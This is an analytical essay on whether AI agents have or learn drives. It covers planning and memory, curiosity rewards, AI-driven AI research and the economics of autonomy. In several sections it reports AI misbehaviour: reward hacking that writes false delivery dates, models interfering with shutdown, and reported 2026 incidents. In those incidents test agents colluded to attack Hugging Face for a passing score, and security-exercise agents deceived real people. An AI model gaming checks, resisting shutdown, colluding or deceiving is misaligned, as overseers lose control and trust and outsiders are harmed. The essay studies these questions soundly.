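As tasks got longer, planning and memory became the main problems. In one planning error, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before it had finished copying the data. A language model did most of the sorting of attempts by type of problem. Its labels agreed well with people's on a sample of 40 attempts, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The people agreed less well with each other, at 0.61, so the boundaries between the types are somewhat blurred.

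The best argument that a drive could help is that systems can forget their goals. When a goal exists only as text, it can drop out of the material the model is reading. Training can build a goal into the model so that it is present at every step, just as the purchasing manager knows without a note that her firm makes pumps.

But an agent on a long task mostly needs to remember details, such as the £4,000 limit on extra freight or the foundry's promise to deliver half the order by Tuesday. No developer could train these into a model in advance, because they change with each order. The scaffold's text file can store them, which is much easier than giving the model a built-in drive to obtain castings.

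Chen and colleagues separate three things that people often confuse: how many steps a task requires, how much text a model can consider at once, and whether the system keeps information for later. A scaffold can take a model through a very long task by summarising as it goes, even if the model can consider only a little text at once. Being able to consider far more text doesn't ensure that a model keeps anything from one day to the next. They also report that the scaffold often limits an agent more than the model does, and that the same model can finish longer tasks in a better scaffold. That would be surprising if agents were held back by the lack of a motive inside the model.

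### Is initiative missing?

*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) lists "goal-directed autonomy" among five areas where AI falls short of human cognition. It criticizes agents for depending on goals from outside and for failing to maintain them over long periods. Employers would obviously want to fix the second shortcoming, but not necessarily the first. An AI purchasing manager may be very good at its job while depending on the firm for its goal, as long as it doesn't lose track of that goal.

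The UK's AI Security Institute asked experts what keeps current systems from automating most mental work. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* describes trouble with tasks that are hard to check, long tasks, messy environments, reliability, learning on the job and original insight. Motivation isn't on that list, although messy environments require some initiative. In one of the paper's examples, Anthropic put Claude in charge of a vending machine business, which didn't make a profit.

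Asking questions is a modest kind of initiative that agents often lack. Scale AI's research director, Bing Liu, told Tech Brew (2025) that agents struggle with ambiguous requirements. In an example from Wang and colleagues, someone asks an agent to list the customers who have left, and the agent invents a definition of "left" instead of finding out which one the company uses. An employee would probably ask, usually because she knows a wrong guess will waste a day. Developers can teach a system to do the same by penalising bad guesses or telling it when to ask.

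Noticing the closure of the seal factory is harder. The firm could assign a broad daily search for trouble, as before, but the search would depend on judging which of a thousand news items matters to a pump manufacturer, and current models are worst at judgement. With a drive to protect the pump line, the software would search harder but be no better at telling an important closure from an unimportant one, so the production director might just get more false alarms.

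### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued instead in his essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that language models lack a worker's ability to improve with practice. He had spent many hours trying to get them to help with jobs like editing transcripts. They were fairly good, but they didn't get better over time as a human assistant would. In his view, people are valuable at work less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up background knowledge, examine their failures and pick up small improvements.

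He compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. As soon as a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends him away and writes instructions for the next student, who has never touched a saxophone. Nobody learns to play well this way, however good the instructions become.

One reply is that developers can do the learning centrally. The Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken had told Patel on his podcast that existing training methods could automate office work even if progress in algorithms stopped, as long as developers collected enough data on the jobs. Patel doubted this because much of what his human editors had learned was little things they noticed about his audience, and nobody had designed a training exercise for each one.

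Experts also disagree about whether learning on the job is essential. AISI mostly interviewed people who expect larger language models to be enough to automate most mental work, but even some of them thought this would require models that keep learning after release. AISI mentions the alternative of letting a model consider more text at once, or use the text better, so that it can read about the job instead of having to remember it.

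Patel seems right that this is a serious limitation, but it's one of memory and training rather than motivation. A purchasing manager who is desperate to improve but wakes up every morning remembering nothing since her first day at the firm will keep making the same mistakes with the foundry. A colleague who doesn't care about purchasing, but remembers everything and follows an instruction to review each late delivery, will probably be the better manager within a month.

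Motivation still helps people learn. People who care about their work, like Patel's editors, review their mistakes without being told to and notice things that nobody thought to include in the review. A firm can tell its software to look for unexpected patterns as well as known problems, but someone has to write an instruction broad enough to catch them. A drive to improve could therefore reduce the need for management somewhat, as it does with human staff, but the software would still need a way to retain what it learned.

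### Four ways for a system to improve

People sometimes talk about "self-improving AI" as though a system that gets better must want to get better. It could improve in at least four ways, and only the last involves a drive:

1. **It keeps notes within a job.** The purchasing software writes down that the foundry answers phone calls but not emails, and reads the note before its next attempt.
2. **Its operator retrains it on records of the job.** An engineer takes a year of purchasing decisions, marks the ones that turned out well and trains the next version on them.
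3. **It does AI research because somebody ordered it to.** A developer tells a system to find a better way of training models, and the developer uses the result in a new model.
4. **It seeks its own improvement unasked.** Software that the firm bought to match invoices starts spending the freight budget on computing power to train itself.

The first way is already common. According to OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, the model can keep notes in Codex, the company's coding agent, when a session grows too long for it to consider all at once. Previously, the software compressed the whole session into a summary, which might leave out why an attempted fix had failed. Astra can now keep that detail in its notes and search earlier parts of the session. This helps with one of the problems Patel described, but only for lessons that can be put into words.

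Retraining can teach a system things that notes can't, such as a feel for when a supplier is bluffing, but it is slower and less selective than using notes. If the engineer rewards the system for every purchase that arrives on time, the next version may learn to be careful about delivery dates or to order too much. The operator decides when to retrain and on what, but may not control which habits the system learns.

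AISI also mentions experimental methods that let a model adjust itself in response to new information, which make retraining harder to distinguish from self-improvement. Nightly updates are still part of an assignment as long as the firm switched them on and can switch them off, even if no engineer looks at each one. The software would be going beyond that assignment if it started hiding its records from an engineer who was about to switch the updates off.

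Self-improvement that nobody asked for belongs on the fifth rung. Omohundro predicted that almost any capable system with a goal would attempt it, but nothing that Patel or AISI found missing from current systems requires it. A firm could get the benefits of experience from notes and retraining, with a person or a written rule determining what the software should get better at.

### Curiosity as an engineered drive

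Developers have deliberately built one narrow drive to learn. In reinforcement learning, a system that rarely scores any points has little to learn from. Some researchers therefore give it extra points for encountering things that it didn't expect:

total reward = task reward + *β* × surprise

Surprise is the difference between what the system predicted and what it observed, and the developer chooses *β*. Suppose a simulated robot earns 1 point for leaving a maze, and *β* is 0.1. The robot gets no bonus for entering a familiar corridor, where surprise is 0. If a corridor differs from its prediction by 4 units, the robot gets a bonus of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 points, which rewards it for going in. Once it can predict what is there, the bonus disappears and it can earn more by exploring elsewhere.

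In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards and colleagues applied a version of this method to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring. Their system beat the average human score without training on examples of human play.

A bonus for surprise can also backfire, because surprise is only a rough substitute for learning something useful. In another 2018 paper, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and other colleagues put a television in a maze and let the system change the channel to a random picture. The system could never learn to predict the pictures, so they kept surprising it, and it took far longer to learn its way to the goal.

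If training leaves a system with a habit of investigating unfamiliar things in every task, whatever its instructions, that habit is a drive. The drive is limited, because the developer chose its target and strength and can train the next version with *β* set to zero. A purchasing system with this drive might waste an afternoon on an obscure supplier's website. It would have no reason to take over the warehouse unless doing so gave it unfamiliar things to investigate.

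Open-ended learning, which continues without any final task, needs some way of choosing what to explore next, because a system that relies on task rewards may never receive one. But the choice doesn't have to come from a drive such as a reward for curiosity. Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga and colleagues showed this with Go-Explore, described in *First return, then explore* (2021). Their software kept a list of places it had reached in a game, returned to one, usually one it had seldom visited, and explored from there. It scored far higher on Montezuma's Revenge than the curiosity method had.

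Go-Explore still favors new places, but it does so through a rule in the search software that a programmer can read and change. An employer could do something similar by assigning topics to explore and replacing them when they stop being useful. This would be harder in a field where even experts don't know which questions are promising. A built-in taste for novelty might be valuable there, though the television example suggests it would have to be much better than a fondness for surprises.

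### AI research as a test case

If any job requires a drive to improve AI, it should be AI research, because the work is to make AI better, it takes months, and its most important decisions are about what to try next. AI systems now do a substantial part of this work.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads". Anthropic reported in September 2026 that this share had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Human staff supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

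In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a review of the model in the newsletter Latent.Space, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki considers Astra to be that intern. The name fits, because an intern may do excellent work on a question but doesn't usually decide what the laboratory should study.

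An outside investigation suggests that this help makes a large difference. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research and published its findings in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on a broad index of abilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of this acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training hadn't caused it.

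Anthropic's employees reported an even larger effect on their own work. Those using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are often poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help. It also covers only the newest model, while the 1.9 covers a whole year, so the two needn't conflict. Outsiders can't check everything behind METR's conclusions either. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, where AI systems design better successors, which design better ones still.)

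On this evidence, the improvement comes from human instructions. METR found that human researchers remained in control and that most of the acceleration came from using AI as a research assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. The ambition to build a better model belongs to Anthropic, OpenAI and their researchers. The companies set that goal, give their systems tasks that serve it, and choose which results to use.

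Tests so far suggest that AI systems have a more basic problem with choosing a research direction than a lack of drive. A drive might seem most useful in this part of the job, since human scientists often pursue a hunch for years because they can't leave it alone, and a system that only did what it was told might never have a hunch worth pursuing. But the models in METR's test did have ideas for new evaluations. The ideas weren't useful, and more determination to pursue them would have produced more unhelpful evaluations. Hong and colleagues similarly found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run.

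A drive could even hinder improvement, since a system that protects its goals by not rewriting itself may be just as reluctant to build a successor. A system working on an assignment has no stake in whether it is replaced, so it can help design its successor, as a consultant can recommend closing her own department's office and move on to the next client.

Recursive self-improvement doesn't require any system to want to improve itself. A company could order one model to design the next, then give each new model the same order. So the absence of drives shouldn't much reassure people who worry about how fast AI might advance.

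Broader assignments would also make it harder to tell whether a system lacked drives. At present, a researcher who assigns a three-day task can usually see what the system did and why. If the assignment were to make the next model as good as possible, gathering data, requesting more computing power and trying to influence the company's priorities could all count as doing the job. A system with a drive to improve AI would do the same things. Anthropic's index and METR's speed estimate can't distinguish such a drive from following the assignment, because they measure how much work AI does and how fast the research goes. The company would learn more by cancelling the project halfway through and checking whether the experiments stopped.

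## Do drives appear in training though nobody asks for them?

If an AI kept running experiments after the company had cancelled the project, the drive to continue would most likely have come from training, since the engineers presumably hadn't built it in. Reinforcement learning rewards results, and a system may get those results through tendencies that nobody asked for.

### What a score teaches

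Suppose a developer trains the purchasing software on thousands of simulated late orders and scores each attempt by whether the castings arrive in time. When the foundry doesn't answer an email, the software at first phones in 30 per cent of attempts and gives up in the rest. The castings arrive in time in 60 per cent of attempts with a phone call and 20 per cent of those without. As a simple stand-in for training, we can multiply the share of each response by its success rate and rescale the results to add up to 1. The new share of phone calls is

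(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.56

A second round raises it to 79 per cent and a third to 92, so the developer has made the software persistent without instructing it to be.

The same process favours gathering information, such as finding out who now handles the account before phoning. It also favours exploiting flaws in the scoring. If the automatic check only reads the date on the delivery note, a version that writes a false date scores as well as one that gets the castings, with less work. The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It* argues that the available training methods reward any cheating a model can get away with, so developers end up with models that cheat. That is a little too pessimistic, since developers can repair a check once they notice the problem, although they can't penalise cheating they don't notice.

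Habits learned this way may carry over to other tasks, because training adjusts a single network that the system uses for everything. Developers want this, as nobody could train a system separately on every late order. But training with the same scores could have taught the purchasing software to phone foundries, to keep trying after a first attempt fails, to get castings, or to make the check pass, and these lessons lead to different behaviour in payroll. Software that had learned to keep trying might pester an employee six times in an afternoon about a missing timesheet, while software that had learned to make checks pass might look for whatever the payroll department uses to check the software's work.

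Anthropic researchers tested this kind of carry-over in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded, such as trying to sabotage research code. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. So what a model learns from a reward depends partly on how the rewarded behaviour is presented to it. The experiment doesn't measure how often bad habits spread in ordinary training, because the researchers chose tasks they knew the model could cheat on.

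### A habit or a goal?

Software that has learned to make checks pass might only have a habit of filling in an early date whenever it sees a date field, like the program that reordered steel by a fixed rule. Or it might represent passing the check as a goal, and look for a way to get a warehouse signature if the firm started requiring one instead. Either could count as a drive if it persisted across tasks, but the argument about catastrophe depends on something like the goal, because only the goal would lead the software to new methods.

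Rohin Shah once described reinforcement learning systems as mostly repeating whatever had worked before, which is closer to a habit than a drive. He was writing before developers used reinforcement learning to train language models on a large scale. Today's agents write out plans before acting, so his description no longer settles whether training produces drives.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, give other reasons to doubt that language model agents hold goals steadily. The model keeps no record from one call to the next, it can answer the same prompt differently each time, small changes of wording can alter its behaviour a great deal, and its only access to the world is through text. These are real problems for a goal that exists only in the scaffold's text file. They matter less for a tendency that training has put into the network itself, such as cheating, because the network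 stays the same from call to call and the model can repeat the behaviour without remembering it.

### Caring only about the current episode

Even a system that plans might not plan beyond the attempt it is being scored on. Developers usually divide reinforcement learning into episodes, separate attempts that each receive a score. Shah argued that we should therefore expect a system to care only about the current episode. A system that spent the episode learning skills and making money for later use would score badly, and training would select against it.

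A commenter replied that training searches for a network that scores well and doesn't directly choose the network's goals. If the network learns that getting more of something is good, it may never learn that later episodes don't count.

Shah's answer works if concern for the future lowers the software's score in training. Suppose an episode lasts 20 days, and the software can use five of them to cultivate suppliers for later orders. A version that does so has only 15 days left to chase the castings, so it will tend to score worse. But if the simulation resets after each episode and nothing carries over, a version that cares about every future order has no reason to cultivate suppliers either. It behaves just like a version that cares only about today's order, so training can't select between them. Their behavior would differ only after the firm gave the software a list of contacts that lasted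 from one order to the next.

So a developer who trains a system in episodes has some reason to expect it to have short-term concerns, but can't be sure that it will. Training a system to have long-term concerns would also be slow. Shah pointed out that a system learning to be a chief executive by trial and error would have to attempt the whole job many times.

### Consistent errors and scattered ones

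A model with an unintended goal should make mistakes that tend in the same direction, while a confused model's mistakes should scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement. They gave a model the same question many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers spread around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

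For example, suppose some castings will take 10 days to arrive, and a model asked four times predicts 11, 11, 15 and 15 days. Its average is 13, so the squared bias is 3<sup>2</sup> = 9. Each answer is 2 days from the average, so the variance is 2<sup>2</sup> = 4. The total error is 9 + 4 = 13, and the error-incoherence is 4/13, or about 0.31. A model that predicted 13 every time would score 0, and one that predicted 7, 7, 13 and 13 would score 1.

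Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on tasks that included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The models usually attempted each one at least 30 times. In every setting, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Harder questions might explain this, since models reason for longer about them. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate but clearly more incoherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible, in which case the result would reflect the questions rather than the models.

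Model size had a less consistent effect. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less scattered on easy questions, but about as scattered or more so on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as network size increased, which means that larger networks improved more at aiming for the right point than at moving steadily towards it. This is mild evidence against the fear that training will produce a system that is very good at pursuing the wrong goal. But these networks learned from perfect examples of how to pursue a single, exactly defined goal, and no employer can supply such examples.

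Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics objected that the paper's measure of coherence can't support this conclusion. RobertM notes in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* that a broken model which always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. In the discussion under his post, the researchers agreed that some of their writing had overstated the implications. They also clarified that they had measured how consistent a model's errors are between attempts, not how consistent the model is when it succeeds.

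That restriction matters a great deal for the question of drives. Suppose the purchasing software gets 999 orders out of 1,000 right and makes scattered mistakes on the last one. Its error-incoherence is 1, although it pursued its goal very steadily. If it also quietly built up a reserve of money during those 999 orders, the measure would not detect this either, because the castings still arrived.

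The study also used tasks whose scoring matched what people wanted fairly well. Hägele and colleagues expect that where the scoring is poor, bias from the training target itself could become the main source of error in very capable models. Their results therefore aren't evidence against models learning drives from faulty scoring. If anything, the researchers think the results make that problem relatively more important.

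### Measuring how hard a model tries

Another way to look for drives is to measure how much of its ability a model uses to pursue a goal, which is how *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness. Because a model that fails may simply lack the skill, the researchers first test the separate skills a task requires. They then compare the model's result on the whole task with what it could have achieved by using those skills fully.

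Suppose the purchasing software can get an accurate quote from any one foundry 95 per cent of the time. If it tried all five foundries, it should get five accurate quotes in about 77 per cent of attempts (0.95<sup>5</sup>). If it does so in only 40 per cent because it often stops after two calls, the shortfall is due to a lack of effort rather than ability.

The researchers tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that required gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out plans. Most of the models didn't use their abilities fully. Each model's goal-directedness, meaning how fully it used its abilities to pursue the assigned goal, was fairly similar across tasks, and encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference. Effort therefore looks like a stable trait of a model. It isn't a drive, though, because it serves whatever goal the user supplies. A company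 buying AI would want this trait. The researchers suggest that developers could train models for higher goal-directedness scores to get more autonomous systems.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes looking inside the model as well as testing its behaviour. The behavioural tests change the agent's surroundings and give it several goals at once, including some that are useful only as steps towards others. The researchers also use probes, small programs meant to read particular information from a network's internal activity. Finding the goal and the planned route in that activity would help to separate a habit from a goal that the model represents. In the example of the false delivery date, a probe might show whether the software tracks what the check will accept or only reacts to the date field.

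### Do models resist being stopped?

Resistance to shutdown would be stronger evidence of a drive, because the model would be trying to continue a task that the person in charge was withdrawing. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, ran the best-known tests and reported them in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Models worked on a series of simple problems and learned partway through that the computer was going to shut down. Several leading models sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish the problems, even when instructed not to. The highest rate of interference was 97 per cent of runs.

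Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were unclear, because they told the models to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown without saying which took priority. When they stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied.

Palisade's results partly support them, since clearer and more emphatic instructions affected how often models resisted. But some models still resisted when the instructions were explicit. Resistance also depended on how much the prompt invoked the model's own survival, which is harder to explain as a wish to finish a list of problems.

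Even clear cases of interference in this experiment wouldn't show that a model has a drive to survive. It may interfere only because a shutdown would keep it from finishing its assignment, just as Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it then couldn't win. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by letting the model finish every problem before they announced the shutdown. Interference then would be much stronger evidence of a survival drive.

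Models' statements about shutdown are weak evidence of whether they have drives. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response almost every time. Someone who saw only one response might have concluded that the model had firm views.

### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research studied what the agents had done and why (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

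OpenAI had given the agents computer security exercises and told them only one kind of solution would count. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises had no solution of that kind. Many agents concluded that their exercise was impossible and began looking for a way to cheat. They believed an automatic judge would read the records of their work and reject a solution obtained in the wrong way, but OpenAI wasn't using such a judge.

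The investigators had an AI model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in how the test would score them, including about 60 for whom this was the main motive. It labeled about 30 as mainly wanting answers or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but many of the agents' messages also show an interest in the scoring.

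In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that they were going beyond the exercise. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part, but ethical doubts rarely changed the agents' behavior much.

Some agents also helped others at the expense of their own scores. They volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail, so that the rest could learn about the test. This is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own episode. The behaviour may have come from training, since OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in some situations. Some agents may also have treated requests from others as instructions. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

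Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its security exercises had acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models attempted the exercise in 122 runs, and agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The most serious actions involved attempts to deceive people. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

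AISI thinks the agents were trying to complete the exercise, which was hard. Nobody had told them not to deceive anyone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it had no permitted solution. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed for a permitted solution, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation.

### Over-eager, driven or confused?

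The simplest reading of these incidents is that the agents pursued an assigned goal too eagerly. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior". The name fits because genies in stories grant a wish without caring what the person meant. This reading suits AISI's case well, because the known actions served the exercise. Such an agent is on the third rung, pursuing an assignment without respecting the limits a sensible person would take for granted.

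It fits the OpenAI case less well. OpenAI had stated one of the limits, and the agents discussed it at length while trying to get around it. They had stopped trying to solve the exercise in the permitted way, as assigned, and were pursuing a passing score instead.

That could mean that training had given them a drive to pass tests, which would become active wherever something scored them. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training in May, so some of the habits may have formed then. But both incidents involved security exercises, where most of the task is finding ways around barriers, so they don't show that the same models would look for the scoring rules while matching invoices. In addition, about 95 per cent of the agents in the OpenAI incident were copies of an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

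Confusion played a part. The OpenAI agents were wrong about the judge, and AISI can't say for certain when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. But an agent can hold a mistaken belief and still have a goal, just as someone who digs for treasure in the wrong field still wants the treasure.

Applying the measure from *The Hot Mess of AI* to the incidents shows why it can't settle the matter. Suppose we score each run 1 if the agent misbehaves and 0 if it doesn't, with 0 as the right result. If a share *p* of runs involve misbehaviour, the squared bias is *p*<sup>2</sup>, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and the total error is *p*. The error-incoherence is therefore

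*p*(1 − *p*) / *p* = 1 − *p*

For Mythos 5 in AISI's exercise, *p* is 9/43, so the incoherence is 0.79. Over 90 per cent of the agents on OpenAI's message board during the attack joined it, so the incoherence there is below 0.1. The formula makes the AISI incident look like mostly noise and the OpenAI incident look like a consistent aim. But an agent in AISI's exercise kept up its deception over many steps, and it counts as noise only because most other runs didn't do the same. The agents in both incidents also influenced one another, so their runs weren't independent. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* makes the related argument that a single measure of incoherence hides failures with different causes and remedies.

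On the present evidence, over-eager pursuit explains most of what happened, though the OpenAI case shows some sign of a learned attraction to scores. Better tests could distinguish between confusion, over-eagerness and a drive. If researchers repeated the exercises but included a permitted solution and told agents accurately how they would be scored, misbehaviour caused by confusion should mostly stop. If they cancelled the exercise halfway through and said that nobody would score it, an over-eager agent should stop. An agent that kept trying to find out how the scoring worked would have a drive.

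Developers could also test where such a drive comes from. They could train two copies of a model on the same programming tasks, one with checks it could cheat on and the other with reliable checks, and then put both to work in a payroll department. If only the copy that had learned to cheat went looking for the department's scoring rules, the developers would know which part of the training to change.

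## What kind of system do firms want?

If developers learn which parts of training produce drives, they can choose whether to remove them, and their choice will depend partly on what customers pay for. The pump manufacturer might well pay more for purchasing software that works without supervision. That doesn't mean it would also pay more for software with aims of its own, though arguments about "agentic AI" often fail to distinguish the two.

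In *AI*, Grace (2026) similarly separates two changes she sees advanced AI bringing at once, a huge supply of cheap mental labour and the arrival of what she calls "new guys". A firm can want the labour without wanting the new guys.

### What a person in the loop costs

Gwern argues that firms will prefer autonomous agents because people slow software down. He relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the original time, and a machine does the rest *s* times as fast as before, then

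speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Suppose an order for castings used to take ten hours of office work, including two hours for the production director to approve it. Software now does the other eight hours' work 50 times as fast. Here *h* is 0.2, and the order takes about two hours and ten minutes, nearly all of it the director's time. The whole process runs about 4.6 times as fast as before, and even infinitely fast software couldn't make it more than 5 times as fast. If the software also did the approving at the same speed, the order would take 12 minutes, and the whole process would be 50 times as fast.

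Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, better software can at most double the firm's speed, leaving it at a severe disadvantage against a rival with no overseer. He adds that firms may replace the person with an AI that is worse in many respects, as long as it is much faster or cheaper.

Involving people can also make the results worse. In one form of chess, humans and programs play as a team. At first, the humans chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Gwern recounts that as the programs improved, from about 2007, teams increasingly won because a human on the other side made a mistake, sometimes just a misclick. *An Economy of AI Agents* cites a fact-checking experiment in which giving the whole job to AI worked better than combining AI with people.

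The same law also limits the argument, because people aren't the only slow part of most businesses. If the foundry needs another 90 hours to make the castings, the whole order takes 92.2 hours with the director's approval and 90.2 without it, so removing that step saves only about 2 per cent of the time. Trading firms are an extreme case because they don't have to wait for anything to be manufactured.

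The firm could also keep the director but use him less. If he approves one order in ten and the software approves the rest, the average order takes about 24 minutes of office work. That is 25 times as fast as before, or half the speedup the firm could get by removing him altogether. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together may slow the move to autonomous agents, but he thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them.

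The firm saves time because the software places an order without waiting for a person. The software can do that on the third rung, with a goal that the director wrote and can delete, so the saving doesn't depend on the software having drives of its own. Gwern says that people want to be at their destination without doing any driving, rather than to get good directions from Google Maps. A car that goes where its passenger asks would give them that, and it would be faster than a car with its own preferences about where to go.

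### Who gains from autonomous AI?

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) compares an economy where AI can do production work by itself with one where it can only give advice. People in the model differ in how much they know. Each takes on work that involves a problem, and can finish it alone only if they know enough to solve the problem. Those who get stuck can ask someone more knowledgeable, whose time is limited. Less knowledgeable people therefore become workers, and more knowledgeable people become "solvers", who deal only with the problems workers can't solve.

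In this model, any firm can rent computing power and turn it into AI agents that all have the same knowledge. Autonomous agents can be workers or solvers, while non-autonomous agents can only be solvers. Ide and Talamàs assume computing power is plentiful compared with human time.

Total output is higher with autonomous AI, because if AI can only advise, there aren't enough people to advise and some computing power sits idle. But the least knowledgeable workers earn more with AI that can only advise, because its help is cheaper. In one of the paper's illustrative cases, an AI agent can solve 85 per cent of problems, and helping a worker takes half as long as doing a piece of work. An autonomous agent could earn 0.85 by working alone, so half its time costs 0.425. A worker who knows nothing and passes every problem to the agent produces 0.85 on average, pays 0.425 for the help and keeps 0.425.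 If the agent can't work alone, the idle computing power pushes the price of its help down to zero, and the same worker keeps the whole 0.85.

The most knowledgeable people tend to prefer autonomous AI, which can do routine work under their direction instead of only competing with them as an adviser. They probably also decide what a firm buys, which is a further reason to expect firms to choose autonomy even where many of their staff would prefer otherwise.

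The model leaves out most of what might deter a firm from using AI agents. Its agents produce nothing when a problem is too hard for them, but they never bankrupt a supplier or empty a bank account. However, they produce the full gain in output without having any preferences. They have a fixed amount of knowledge and do the work a firm gives them.

### Staff who stick to their job

Grace doubts that economic pressure will favour the most agentic systems possible. She offers a small piece of what she calls anecdotal evidence, which is that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who try to advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. For example, a zealous purchasing manager hired to buy castings might work out that the firm would earn more by closing the pump line and renting out the factory as storage. Even if she were right, the firm might prefer a manager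 who kept to buying castings.

Grace argues that the harder a system pursues a written objective, the more it damages whatever the buyer left out, and that this will hurt the buyer in small ways long before it threatens anyone's survival. She therefore expects buyers to favour an intermediate level of agency that gets them much of what they want without side effects that cancel the gain.

In a talk called *Will AI end everything?* (2023), she gives the example of a wedding planner. Someone who hires one would like the planner to choose the flowers and the music, but not to start fixing problems in the family to improve the seating arrangement.

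One could reply that people would object mainly because she would do it badly. If she were known to be very good at handling family quarrels and money as well as flowers, her clients might ask her simply to make their lives better. On this view, software companies sell narrow products because those are easier to make well, and buyers will ask for products that do more as the products improve.

This is convincing about how much work people will hand over. The pump manufacturer will surely give good purchasing software more to do. But the clients in the reply ask the planner to do more, which broadens her assignment without giving her an agenda of her own. Many couples would have minded if she had mended the quarrel uninvited, however well it went. Firms do value some initiative they didn't ask for, such as the manager's warning about the rubber seals, but the manager left the decision to the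 director.

Other critics of Grace's argument think the difficulty of the goal matters more than what the buyer prefers. Software can plan a route between two towns by familiar methods. But a system that achieves something nobody has achieved before must, almost by definition, have found a new method, and many new methods involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. Goals also get harder as rivals buy the same software. Once every pump maker's software can get the foundry's best price, a pump maker needs something cleverer to get a better price than its competitors.

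These critics agree that people won't knowingly buy systems that bring disaster, but they worry that buyers won't be able to tell which systems those are. A firm can learn to avoid software that pesters its suppliers, because the suppliers complain, but it can't learn this way from harm it never notices, or from a safety method that works well up to some level of ability and then suddenly fails. Grace's middle level is therefore reassuring only if the side effects of too much agency show up while they are still small.

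### How much agency would a buyer choose?

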